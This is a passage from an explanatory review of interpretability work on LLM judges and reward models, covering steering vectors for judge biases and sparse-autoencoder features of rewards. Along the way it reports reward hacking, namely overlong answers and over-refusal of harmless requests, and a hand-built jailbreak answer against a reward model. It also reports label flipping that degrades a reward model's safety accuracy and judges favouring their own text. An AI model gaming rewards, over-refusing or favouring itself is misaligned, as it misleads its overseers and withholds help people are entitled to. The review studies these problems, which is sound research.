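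A single direction also misses much of a cue's effect. The first principal component accounted for 39 to 47% of the variation in the shifts, depending on the cue, and the first five together accounted for 83 to 89%. In Xu and colleagues' two-dimensional map of the layer-25 activations, clean prompts formed a tight cluster and most prompts with cues lay far from it, whether the cue was favourable or not. Position on the map had no visible relation to the score. Much of the displacement may therefore reflect the presence of a cue, regardless of its effect on the rating.

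### Steering the ice answer's score

Xu and colleagues applied the steering formula, h′ = h + αv, at one layer at a time. Suppose the ice answer's activations are (1, 6) without the note and (4, 2) with it. Adding v to the clean run with α = 5 gives (1, 6) + 5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (4, 2). If later layers lower the expected rating by 0.35 for each unit moved along v, the rating falls from 7.1 to 5.35, even though the prompt contains no note. With the note still in the prompt, α = −5 turns (4, 2) back into (1, 6) and raises the rating from 5.35 to 7.1.

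Xu and colleagues searched for the strength that changed scores the most while keeping outputs valid and limiting the disruption to their ranking. They measured the change by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every score moves in the same direction, this distance equals the change in the average score. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in points. The first column of figures shows the effect of writing the cue into the answer, and the others show the effects of adding a direction to clean prompts.

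| Cue | Cue in the text | Matching direction | Random directions | Other cues' directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disliked it | 1.66 | 3.43 | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| Extremist author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 0.28 | 1.04 |
| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Shortened wording | 0.61 | 1.46 | 0.19 | – |
| Unreviewed AI output | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Carefully revised | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.14 | – |

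Steering had roughly twice the effect of the cues themselves, so it does not accurately reproduce what a cue does. In the invented example, this would be like steering at a strength of about 10 when the note moves the activations by only 5 units. If the direction explains why the ice answer lost points, steering by 5 units should lower its score by as much as the note does.

The last row of the table also conflicts with the earlier results. The Wasserstein distance there is 0.38, but in the earlier results a claim of careful revision raised the average score by 0.77, and the distance can't be smaller than the difference between averages. The 0.38 must therefore come from different answers or a different version of the cue.

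Five of the six largest effects came from steering at layer 31, the last in the model, and the sixth came from layer 30. After layer 31, only a normalisation and the output layer remain, so the edit changes the logits of the ratings almost directly. A large effect at this layer means that v lines up with the output weights for low ratings, which is little evidence about how the judge processed the note. Nadaf's last-layer experiments with reward models had the same problem.

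Steering in earlier layers had smaller but more informative effects. At layer 15, steering along a direction for the reviewer note at a strength of 5.7 changed scores by 1.74 points, close to the 1.66 points from the note itself, and every output remained a valid score. The remaining half of the network still had to convert the shift into a lower rating.

Subtracting the direction from prompts with a cue worked less well than adding it to clean ones. Subtraction closed 62% of the gap between the two score distributions for missing citations, 61% for the reviewer note and 52% for unreviewed output. If the ice answer followed the pattern for reviewer notes, its score would rise from 5 to about 6.2. Xu and colleagues say this restored scores to near baseline, but 38 to 48% of the gap remained.

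They compare these figures with a text-based repair, in which a language model rewrote the answer to remove the cue. This closed only 9 to 15% of the gap. But the reviewer note is a single added line, and deleting it would restore the original prompt exactly. They did not compare against deletion because a deployed judge would not come with labels showing which lines to delete, but a rewrite that closes 9% of the gap is still a weak baseline.

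### Random directions, other cues and held-out answers

Xu and colleagues checked whether the size of the push caused the effect by repeating the steering at the same layer and strength with five random directions per cue. The matching direction had about 6 to 11 times the average effect of the random ones. They report a factor of ten or more in their summary, but only the reviewer-note cue reaches that. The result still rules out the size of the push as the main cause, though the test is fairly easy to pass, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the few directions that affect the rating.

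Xu and colleagues recognise this weakness and add a second control, replacing each cue's direction with those of three other cues. If every direction just meant "lower score", the replacements should have worked equally well. Their effects were intermediate, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the cues share a small subspace in which each has its own direction.

This conclusion is less secure than it seems. The test adds directions to clean prompts, which contain no cue for a direction to match, so the effect should depend mainly on the direction and its strength. The direction for an extremist author changed scores by 2.65 points at a strength of 58. In the test for missing citations, at a strength of 62, it was one of three replacements whose average effect was 0.71. Even if the other two had no effect, a change of 2.65 from this one would give an average of 0.88. The two tests used different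 sets of answers and possibly different layers, which could explain the mismatch but could also explain why the matching directions did better.

The third control checks for overfitting. Xu and colleagues split the affected pairs into five groups, estimated the direction on four and applied it to the fifth. Subtracting it still closed 45 to 54% of the gap, so the direction captures something that different answers share.

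However, all five groups contained only answers that had lost at least 2 points because of the cue, so the test can't show what the same edit does to an answer without a note. Adding the direction lowers clean scores, so subtracting it would presumably raise them. A developer who used the edit to correct scores would need to know which answers to apply it to, or risk inflating the scores of the others.

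### What the selection does to the direction

In the invented example, suppose the first entry indicates whether the note is present and the second determines the rating. Both entries change in every selected pair, so v contains both. Steering along v would lower the rating through the second entry even if the first had no effect. Pairs in which the note left the rating unchanged would help separate the two, since their shifts would be like (3, 0), but the selection removes them.

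The problem is worst in the last layers, where the activations already contain the rating the judge is about to give. The difference in activations between a run that outputs 7 and one that outputs 5 therefore partly reflects the ratings themselves, whatever caused them to differ. Choosing activations far from the clean cluster also makes clean and biased activations look easier to separate than they are in the full data.

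Xu and colleagues defend the selection by comparing it to a case-control study, arguing that if a cue doesn't move the score, there is no scoring failure to explain. That is reasonable for describing failures, but an explanation should also account for why the same note lowers one answer's score and leaves another's unchanged, which requires including pairs whose scores didn't change. It would also help to estimate a direction from clean answers that scored 7 and 5 for ordinary reasons. If steering along that direction worked equally well, the bias direction would probably have little to do with notes specifically.

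Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to change the score, and they suggest path patching to test whether the judge ordinarily uses it. Projections onto the directions also help predict which answers will lose points on benchmarks outside the training data, but this can't show whether the judge ordinarily uses the directions.

The directions are partly similar across models. Xu and colleagues aligned the activations of the three judges and found cosine similarities of 0.47 to 0.62 between the judges' directions for the same cue. Mukherjee and Sitaram also report that bias directions from one judge can shift another judge's score, although each judge encodes the bias in its own coordinates.

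### Switching off position heads

In their 41-judge study, Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the attention heads that ranked highest for position bias, which reduced the bias by 33 to 54%. Switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%, so general damage to the judge can't account for the result.

Suppose a judge picks the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30%, although the better answer is equally likely to be in either position. A 44% reduction, the single figure that Mukherjee and Sitaram give in their appendix, would shrink the gap between positions from 40 percentage points to about 22.

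Removing heads selected on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so these heads probably don't just respond to a quirk of the first dataset. The rest of the bias probably remained partly because MLP layers carry more of the indirect effect of surface biases than attention does, as the same study found. Other heads may also compensate for the removed ones.

Switching off heads would need only one run per pair, while averaging over both orders needs two, but it would have to remove more of the bias to compete with averaging on accuracy. Reducing position bias also does not guarantee better verdicts, since accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs fell after averaging over both orders.

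Xu and colleagues describe two earlier methods that also target position bias inside the model. SteerFair (Adila and colleagues, 2024) learns a direction from unlabelled examples of false rules, such as a link between an option's position and its correctness, and steers the model away from that direction. The study covers models that answer questions, so it doesn't show that the same edit works when a model grades someone else's answer. PINE modifies the attention computation and needs no training.

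### Removing length without improving the verdict

To reduce length bias, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a linear probe to predict length from the residual stream and used its weights as a direction. They then removed the length subspace from the activations while the judge ran. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11. They don't state the unit, but the change of sign suggests that the edit left a weaker bias in the opposite direction. The judges' agreement with human labels did not change.

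A hypothetical set of 100 pairs shows how length bias can nearly disappear without any gain in accuracy. The longer answer is better in 60 pairs and the shorter one in 40.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the longer answer is better | 54 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| Correct when the shorter answer is better | 12 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Correct in total | 66 | 66 |
| Picks the longer answer | 82 times | 54 times |

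The judge picks the longer answer far too often before the edit and slightly too rarely after it. The edit removes the bias toward long answers but does not reduce the number of errors, because it corrects 14 verdicts and makes 14 correct ones wrong.

A bias measure alone is therefore a poor test of a repair. A judge that chose between answers at random would have no length bias. Reporting only the fall from 0.41 to −0.11 could make the edit look like a success, even though people using the judge to choose between answers would gain nothing on average.

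Removing length did not improve agreement with people, as it should have if length were merely overriding a sound estimate of quality at the end of the computation. Yet probes on the same kind of activations can predict human preferences beyond what length explains. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that removing the bias is not enough and that one has to read out the preference signal separately.

Another possible explanation is that longer answers are often better on ordinary benchmarks, so the edit removes a useful clue along with the bias. The length direction may also overlap with information about quality, the same problem that arises when researchers regress surface features out of a probe's inputs. The first explanation would not work for LLMBar's adversarial pairs, because the judges did worse than chance on those and replacing their verdicts with coin flips would have improved accuracy.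 Results for each benchmark would help decide between these explanations.

Removing a direction is a better test of whether a judge relies on it than adding one, because removal shows what the judge does without that information. When Mukherjee and Sitaram steered along the bias directions instead, the verdict flipped in about 67% of cases. This shows that the directions can control the output, but strong steering could flip a verdict even if the judge hadn't relied on those directions before.

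### Judges that prefer their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. In one of Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests, judges' own answers won 55.3% of comparisons, and the tendency was stronger in larger models (a rank correlation of 0.63 with size). A judge that prefers its own answer may be right, because authorship, unlike a reviewer note, can correlate with real differences in quality.

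Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove only the unjustified preference. They had Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 summarise 1,000 BBC articles from XSum, then asked Llama which summary was better. They used the majority vote of Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference verdict, and checked 283 of these verdicts by hand. They ran every comparison in both orders and discarded those in which the order changed the result.

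The remaining comparisons fall into three groups. In unjustified self-preference, Llama chose its own summary but the panel chose GPT-3.5's. In justified self-preference, both chose Llama's summary. In unbiased agreement, both chose GPT-3.5's. A good intervention should reverse all of Llama's verdicts in the first group and none in the other two.

Barzdukas and colleagues built steering vectors in two ways. The contrastive method subtracts the average activations of biased judgments from those of unbiased ones. The optimisation method starts from a few strongly biased examples and adjusts a vector by gradient descent until Llama is likely to choose the other model's summary rather than its own. They built each kind of vector both from prompts that labelled each summary with its author and from prompts that did not.

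The table shows the percentage of verdicts each method reversed. The last column is calculated from these figures for a hypothetical test with 100 comparisons in each group. Without intervention, 200 of the 300 verdicts would match the panel's.

| Method | Unjustified self-preference | Justified self-preference | Unbiased agreement | Matching the panel, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector, authors labelled | 97 | 93 | 20 | 184 |
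| Contrastive vector, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 | 187 |
| Optimised vector, authors labelled | 23 | 78 | 83 | 62 |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 49 | 11 | 8 | 230 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0 | 100 | 88 | 12 |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified verdicts, but none improved the total in this calculation. The real totals would depend on the size of each group. Fine-tuning corrected fewer unjustified verdicts but did much less damage to the others. It had the advantage of training on examples from all three groups.

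The last row is hard to believe, because it would mean that a warning about self-preference left every unjustified verdict in place and reversed every justified one. The figures would make more sense if 100 and 88 were the percentages of verdicts that stayed the same, but the paper labels the whole table as reversals.

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear representation. A simpler explanation for the contrastive vectors is that they mean "choose the other model's summary". Such a vector would reverse every verdict that favoured Llama's summary, justified or not, and leave the rest alone, and the contrastive vectors came close to this pattern. The optimised vectors were explicitly trained to make the model choose the other summary, but one reversed about half of the verdicts in both correct groups, which looks more like general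 disruption.

The vectors also moved the average probability that Llama would choose its own summary towards the panel's rate. This shift is weak evidence of fairness. If Llama chose its own summary in 80 of 100 comparisons and the panel chose it in 50, reversing any 30 of those 80 verdicts would match the panel's rate, even if all 30 had been correct.

Position bias remained a problem despite the filtering, and Barzdukas and colleagues think it may have contributed to the damage in the two correct groups. They recommend scoring summaries one at a time in future work. Pointwise scores would also show whether steering lowers the judge's rating of its own summary or raises its rating of the other, which a choice between two summaries can't show.

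Interventions could also target the judge's recognition of its own writing. Barzdukas and colleagues report that earlier research found that language models recognise and favour their own text, that stronger recognition goes with stronger preference, and that fine-tuning can intensify both. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery used contrastive steering to control this recognition in a closely related Llama model.

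A judge might favour its own summaries because their wording is familiar, without representing who wrote them, so being able to control recognition doesn't by itself show that recognition causes the preference. An experimenter could test this by suppressing the recognition direction while the judge compares summaries whose authors are hidden. If recognition causes the bias, the judge should choose its own summaries less often when they aren't better, but still choose them when they are.

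## Sparse features in reward models

Xu and colleagues could estimate a direction for the reviewer note because they already knew which cue to look for. Sparse autoencoders find directions without a list of cues. Researchers use them to split a reward into contributions from many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable property of the text, such as a refusal or a worked calculation. How well these contributions explain the reward depends on how accurately the features are labelled.

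### How a reward becomes an itemized sum

A model can represent more concepts than its activation vector has entries by spreading each concept over many entries, so a single entry rarely has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector in a longer but mostly empty form. Its encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of M feature strengths, f₁ to f_M, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder gives each feature a fixed direction d_i and rebuilds the vector as

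ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + a

where a is a learned constant vector. Training brings ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping few features active. In a common design called TopK, the encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

Because a reward model's last step is linear, this split carries over to the reward. Let e = h − ĥ be the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the features miss. Substituting ĥ + e for h in r = w · h + b gives

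r = f₁(w · d₁) + … + f_M(w · d_M) + constant + w · e

The constant is w · a + b. Each feature has a fixed weight, w · d_i, which is the change in reward per unit of feature strength. With w = (0.5, −1, 2), as in the earlier toy model, a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a weight of 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. At a strength of 2.4, it lowers the reward by 1.2 points.

The table shows an invented scorecard for the ice answer, with contributions in points.

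| Item | Weight | Without the note | With the note | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a cause step by step | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Uses scientific terms | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Ends with a clear conclusion | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Rambles | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Mentions bad reviews | −0.5 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Constant | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
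| Reward | | 4.0 | 1.9 | −2.1 |

The feature for bad reviews accounts for 1.2 of the 2.1 lost points. The reconstruction error, which no feature explains, accounts for another 0.5, nearly a quarter of the drop. The error looks small in each column, but only differences between rewards are meaningful, and because the error changes sign between the columns, its two magnitudes add. Leaving out the error would make the drop appear to be 1.6 points.

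An autoencoder can also rebuild h quite accurately and still get the reward wrong. In the toy model, an error of 0.2 changes the reward by 0.1 if it is in the first entry and by 0.4 if it is in the third. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty to the training objective for the squared difference between w · h and w · ĥ.

The sum holds only if the autoencoder is applied to the vector that the output layer multiplies by w. The calculation is then the same as attribution by layer, with feature directions in place of components. If the autoencoder is applied at an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform the features before they reach the reward, so measuring a feature's effect requires an intervention.

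Researchers label sparse features after the features have been learned. They collect the passages where a feature is strongest and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. ArmoRM's developers instead named its objectives first, then trained it on ratings for each.

### Early studies

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues looked for traces of a known reward in Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. A script, rather than a separate reward model, computed the reward by adding up sentiment values for the words Pythia wrote, positive for words like "happy" and negative for words like "sad". The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Pythia to raise this total, then trained autoencoders on the layers that had changed most.

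Autoencoders find somewhat different features each time they are trained, so one study trained two of different sizes and kept the features that appeared in both. GPT-4 described each feature, then used only the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each word. The study scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues rewarded Pythia-70m for continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Of 50 feature descriptions for the tuned model, 21 mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 for the untuned model. They considered even 13 implausibly high and suspected that the sample texts had inflated the counts. All the samples were film reviews, so a feature for any negative opinion would look like a feature for negative film reviews. They concluded that the experiment had not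 shown that Pythia had internalised the reward.

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) studied an actual reward model with 7 billion parameters. They searched for the features that raised or lowered its output most, then used them to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to isolate brittle features that might explain why reward models give contradictory judgments when a text is paraphrased. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to seven preference datasets, which can show what annotators reward but not what a model trained on their choices has learned.

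### Safety features in two small reward models

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 answer pairs from two safety datasets. Three quarters of the way through each model, they placed an autoencoder with 16,384 features, at most 64 of which could be active at once. They trained the autoencoder first on general text and then on the last token of each sentence in the safety data, because they expected safety to depend more on context than on single words.

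To find safety features, they added up each feature's strength over all the preferred answers (S⁺) and all the rejected ones (S⁻) and calculated

s = (S⁺ − S⁻) / (S⁺ + S⁻ + C)

where C is the average of S⁺ + S⁻ over all features. C keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. If C is 1,000, a feature with totals of 800 and 200 scores 600/2,000 = 0.3, while one with totals of 8 and 2 scores only 0.006. GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with a rating of 5.

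To check GPT-4o's ratings, people rated 500 randomly chosen features. The human and GPT-4o ratings were identical for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than 2. But this checks only whether a feature concerns safety, because the scale gives a 5 to both unsafe content and refusals.

Two of Shi and colleagues' examples show why that matters. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the feature's score of 0.59 means it was more active in the preferred answers, which are supposed to be the safer ones. It may respond to any discussion of such material, including refusals that name it. They list another feature among the unsafe ones, although both GPT-4o and a human describe it as concerned with avoiding harm.

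In their main test, Shi and colleagues altered the preference data. They scored each answer by adding the strengths of the safe features, subtracting those of the unsafe ones and dividing by the answer's length. A pair's score is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. They reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models on the altered data and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent after they reversed 5% of the labels, chosen in three ways.

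| Labels reversed | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random pairs | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Pairs chosen by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Pairs chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Using the features to choose which labels to reverse lowered safety accuracy the most and did not lower chat accuracy. Reversing 0.5% of the labels this way, about 500 pairs, lowered the 1B model's safety accuracy to 83.1%. The features therefore work well for finding the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety.

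This is weaker evidence about how the original reward models score an answer, because the experiment uses the features only to sort training data. A simpler sorting rule might work too. In the highest-scoring examples that Shi and colleagues print, the preferred answer usually refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies, so a search for phrases like "I cannot" might find many of the same pairs. They did not test such a search, but they did rank pairs with GPT-4o-mini. Reversing 5% of the labels based on that ranking left safety accuracy at 91.9%.

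They also removed the lowest-scoring pairs, treating them as mislabelled. Removing 4% raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2% in the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5% in the 3B model. These gains are not large compared with the noise, since removing random pairs gave the 1B model anywhere from 91.2 to 93.0%. A correctly labelled pair can also score low. In one example, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The preferred answer gives writing advice and the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning. The pair scores low because the features count the refusal as safe.

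Only a small additional experiment tests the features' effect on the reward. Shi and colleagues multiplied the strength of one feature, associated with refusals and discouraging violence, by five while the model scored answers. The reward of the preferred answer rose by 1.04 points on average in 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. They did not repeat this with other features for comparison. The small effect on chat is unsurprising, because multiplying a feature's strength changes nothing where the feature is inactive.

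### Itemizing a reconstructed reward

Beigi and colleagues consider a case where the reward model is unavailable. They start with a language model before and after reinforcement learning and look for a reward that would account for the change. They give a network with 98 million parameters a set of five answers to one prompt, one from the tuned model and four from the original. The network assigns each answer a reward r_i, and training adjusts it to identify the tuned model's answer, using

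P(answer i is from the tuned model) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r₅))

When the set contains only one original answer, this becomes the Bradley-Terry objective, except that the preferred answer is the one the tuned model wrote rather than the one a person chose.

To test the method, Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and compared each reward model with its reconstruction. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 for ArmoRM to 0.89 for UltraRM. The reconstruction and the original ranked the two answers differently in 12 to 16% of pairs. When the researchers trained new language models on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 chose their answers over those of the original tuned models 46 to 49% of the time, so the new and original models' answers were about equally good.

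They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the reconstructed reward into contributions from individual features, looking for those behind reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without giving better answers. By their estimate, the method needs 100 to 500 known hacked answers. It flags a feature if its average contribution on these answers is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual average. For example, a feature that normally contributes 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would be flagged if it averaged 0.5 on hacked answers.

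For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, this flagged 22 features, which Beigi and colleagues sorted into elaboration (8), restatement (6), unnecessary caveats (5) and padded lists (3). For a model that refused too often, it flagged 19 features, which represented refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. GPT-4o labelled each feature using the 100 passages where that feature was strongest, and Beigi and colleagues report no human check of the labels. All the passages came from hacked answers, which could cause the problem Marks and colleagues had with film reviews. A feature for lists of any kind would look like a feature for padded lists if GPT-4o saw it only in padded answers.

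The total contribution of the flagged features distinguished hacked answers from others with a score of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original reward scored 0.68 to 0.72. On overlong answers, the features scored 0.88 and a rule based on length scored 0.79. The abstract lists a precision above 90%, but the results contain no such figure. The closest is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is between 0.78 and 0.84.

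Beigi and colleagues also retrained the tuned models on a corrected reward, which penalises the flagged contributions. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the best of five existing methods reduced them to 14.5%. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. These results suggest that the flagged features, as a group, track hacking. But a single probe trained on the same hacked answers might work just as well as a penalty, without individual features or labels. They did not compare the two.

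The scorecard also describes a reconstruction of the reward model rather than the original. Two networks can give similar scores for different reasons, so a padding feature in the reconstruction is evidence about how the tuned model writes, but only indirect evidence about what the original reward model computes. Beigi and colleagues don't report how much of the reconstructed reward the autoencoder misses, so the size of the scorecard's error line is unknown.

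### A reward model that scores only features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, remove the error line by building a reward model, called SARM, whose score depends on nothing but features:

r = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_M w_M

They train an autoencoder on the middle-layer activations of a Llama 3 model, taken at the last token of each sentence in about a billion tokens of general text. They then discard the decoder and the layers above the middle one. With the encoder frozen, they train the remaining Llama layers and the weights w_i on 80,000 preference pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama yields a reward model with 4.3 billion parameters. The table shows its percentage accuracy on RewardBench 2. The overall score is the average of six categories, three of which appear here.

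| Model | Overall | Factuality | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 73.6 | 68.5 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| SARM-4B, random encoder | 68.4 | 65.7 | 88.9 | 64.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 71.8 | 69.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 65.7 | 82.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 72.3 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| SARM-2B | 62.5 | 55.6 | 84.9 | 56.0 |

SARM-4B beats Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model, by 1.8 points. Most of that lead comes from Ties, a category of questions with several equally good answers. Without Ties, SARM-4B averages 72.4 and Skywork-Llama-8B averages 71.7. The results support Zhang and colleagues' claim that an itemized score can be as accurate as a conventional one, at least at this model size.

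These results do not show that the features improve accuracy. Testing this would require training an ordinary output layer on the same half of Llama with the same data. Replacing the encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the overall score by 5.2 points, but this shows only that the pretrained encoder is better than a random one of the same size.

Because each feature has its own weight, a developer can change what SARM rewards without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues used one benchmark and the method from *SAFER* to pick a safety feature, multiplied its weight by a constant, and then scored the answers in RewardBench 2. The rewards for preferred answers to safety questions rose clearly, while the distribution of all other rewards barely changed.

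Part of this result follows from the formula, since doubling a weight adds f_i w_i to the reward wherever the feature is active and nothing elsewhere. The experiment also provides evidence that a feature chosen on one benchmark responds to the same kind of answer on another. However, the "other" group combines rejected answers to safety questions with every answer on every other subject, so the rewards of the rejected safety answers could have risen too without visibly moving that group's distribution. Zhang and colleagues also don't report whether the change made the model's preferences more accurate.

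### A small network on feature directions

In *SparseRM*, also presented at AAAI, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and use autoencoders published by other groups. They count how often each feature is active on preferred and on rejected answers, and choose the 128 features most typical of each. They then take the dot product of h with the direction of each of these 256 features and feed the results to a small network that outputs the score. The network has 0.13 million trainable parameters, while the reward models they fine-tuned for comparison have 39 to 108 million.

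The small network has a hidden layer, so the effect of one input can depend on the others, and the score is not an itemized sum despite its name. The dot products also differ from feature strengths. Suppose feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8). If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 2, then h = (2, 0). The dot products are 2 and 1.2, so feature 2 appears active although its strength is zero. A label based on where feature 2 is active would not describe the dot product of 1.2.

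The next table shows the percentage of test pairs the small network ranked correctly with different inputs, using activations from Gemma 2 9B and about 1,000 training pairs.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation vector | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Dot products with feature directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
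| Feature strengths | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

SparseRM did better than most of the fine-tuned reward models on all three datasets, which is useful when labelled data is scarce. But random directions scored within 3 points of the chosen ones, so most of the accuracy comes from information that is already easy to extract from the language model's activations, as in the probing studies. The feature strengths, which are the quantities a person could hope to interpret, did worse than the dot products in every case.

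Liu and colleagues argue that feature directions generalize better than full activation vectors to text unlike the training data. When they used each kind of reward model to filter data for tuning Gemma, feature directions gave higher accuracy, by 1.2 points on SafeRLHF, 0.9 on Red-Teaming and 0.3 on TruthfulQA. The two safety datasets have 1,000 test pairs each, so sampling error alone is more than a point. In the conference paper, Liu and colleagues describe SparseRM as interpretable, but they don't name any of the 256 features or adjust one to see what happens.

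### Itemized is not the same as explained

SARM comes closest to producing a transparent score. Anyone can list the active features, multiply each one's strength by its weight, and add the results to get the exact reward. Developers can also use the list to work out practical things, such as how far the reward would fall if they set one weight to zero.

The sum does not show why a feature was active. The lower half of Llama computes the feature strengths, and that half is as hard to interpret as any other network of its size. In the invented scorecard, the ice answer earns 2 points for its step-by-step explanation, but we can't tell from the sum whether the model followed the steps or only responded to words like "because". Finding out would require methods from earlier sections, such as patching.

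The list of active features is also long, with up to 192 of SARM-4B's 65,536 features active for each answer at the sparsity Zhang and colleagues chose. They had GPT-4o label features from the passages that activated them in another preference dataset, and features that were rarely or never active there have no label.

The published examples also raise doubts about some of the labels. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but its examples include the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature responds to polite closing lines, its weight means that SARM rewards a surface cue. A sentence about making code reusable appears as an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". GPT-4o also scored how consistent each feature's examples were, but this did not test the labels on new text. Zhang and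 colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match concepts people care about.

SARM's training freezes the encoder but keeps changing the layers below it to make the rewards fit the preference data. Those layers could learn to activate a feature on any answer people tend to prefer, because the feature's weight is positive, so a feature that had one clear meaning in the original Llama might then have several. Zhang and colleagues label the features after this training, so the labels describe the final features, but the autoencoder's original training no longer gives a reason to expect one meaning per feature.

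Two autoencoders can reconstruct the same activation perfectly and still produce different lists of features. Suppose h = (2, 2) and w = (1, 0.5), so the reward is 3. An autoencoder with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would produce two features, contributing 2 points and 1 point. An autoencoder with the single direction (1, 1) would produce one feature with a strength of 2, contributing all 3 points. If the two features mean "accurate" and "clear", the single one means something like "good explanation". Both lists are exact, but the shorter, sparser one explains less. Checking which features reappear in a second autoencoder, as Marks and colleagues did, shows how much the list depends on the choice of autoencoder.

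A feature's label also has to predict when the feature is active on new text. If a feature responds to bad reviews, it should be active when a note reports bad reviews in different words and inactive when a note reports good reviews.

### Features that marked finished solutions

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, ran controls on labels of this kind and found that the features they had hoped would represent good reasoning did not do so. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a public collection written during reinforcement learning, and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it read them. Llama-3.1-8B is a text generator here, and they used the rewards only to choose and sort the solutions.

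The researchers used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separated the two groups of solutions. The score is near 1 when each solution lies much closer to its own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap. It was 0.005 with all the features, and rose to 0.79 when the researchers kept only the features that individually separated the groups and plotted the solutions in two dimensions. The higher score is close to circular, because they had selected those features for separating these same solutions.

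Nagilla and colleagues then looked for simpler differences between the groups. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% contained a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the others. All the high-reward solutions closed their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the others, and their median length was 1,211 words, compared with 453. A classifier given only these three properties scored 0.70 at telling the groups apart. A classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to activations, scored 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions.

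They conclude that the features mostly mark whether a solution is finished. That is plausible, but the features could also respond to other cues. The 0.70 is imprecise (±0.20), and the word-based classifier still scored 0.83 after they removed phrases linked to the final answer, so other differences in vocabulary, perhaps from different kinds of problem, must also help separate the groups. In either case, the features need not reflect the quality of the reasoning.

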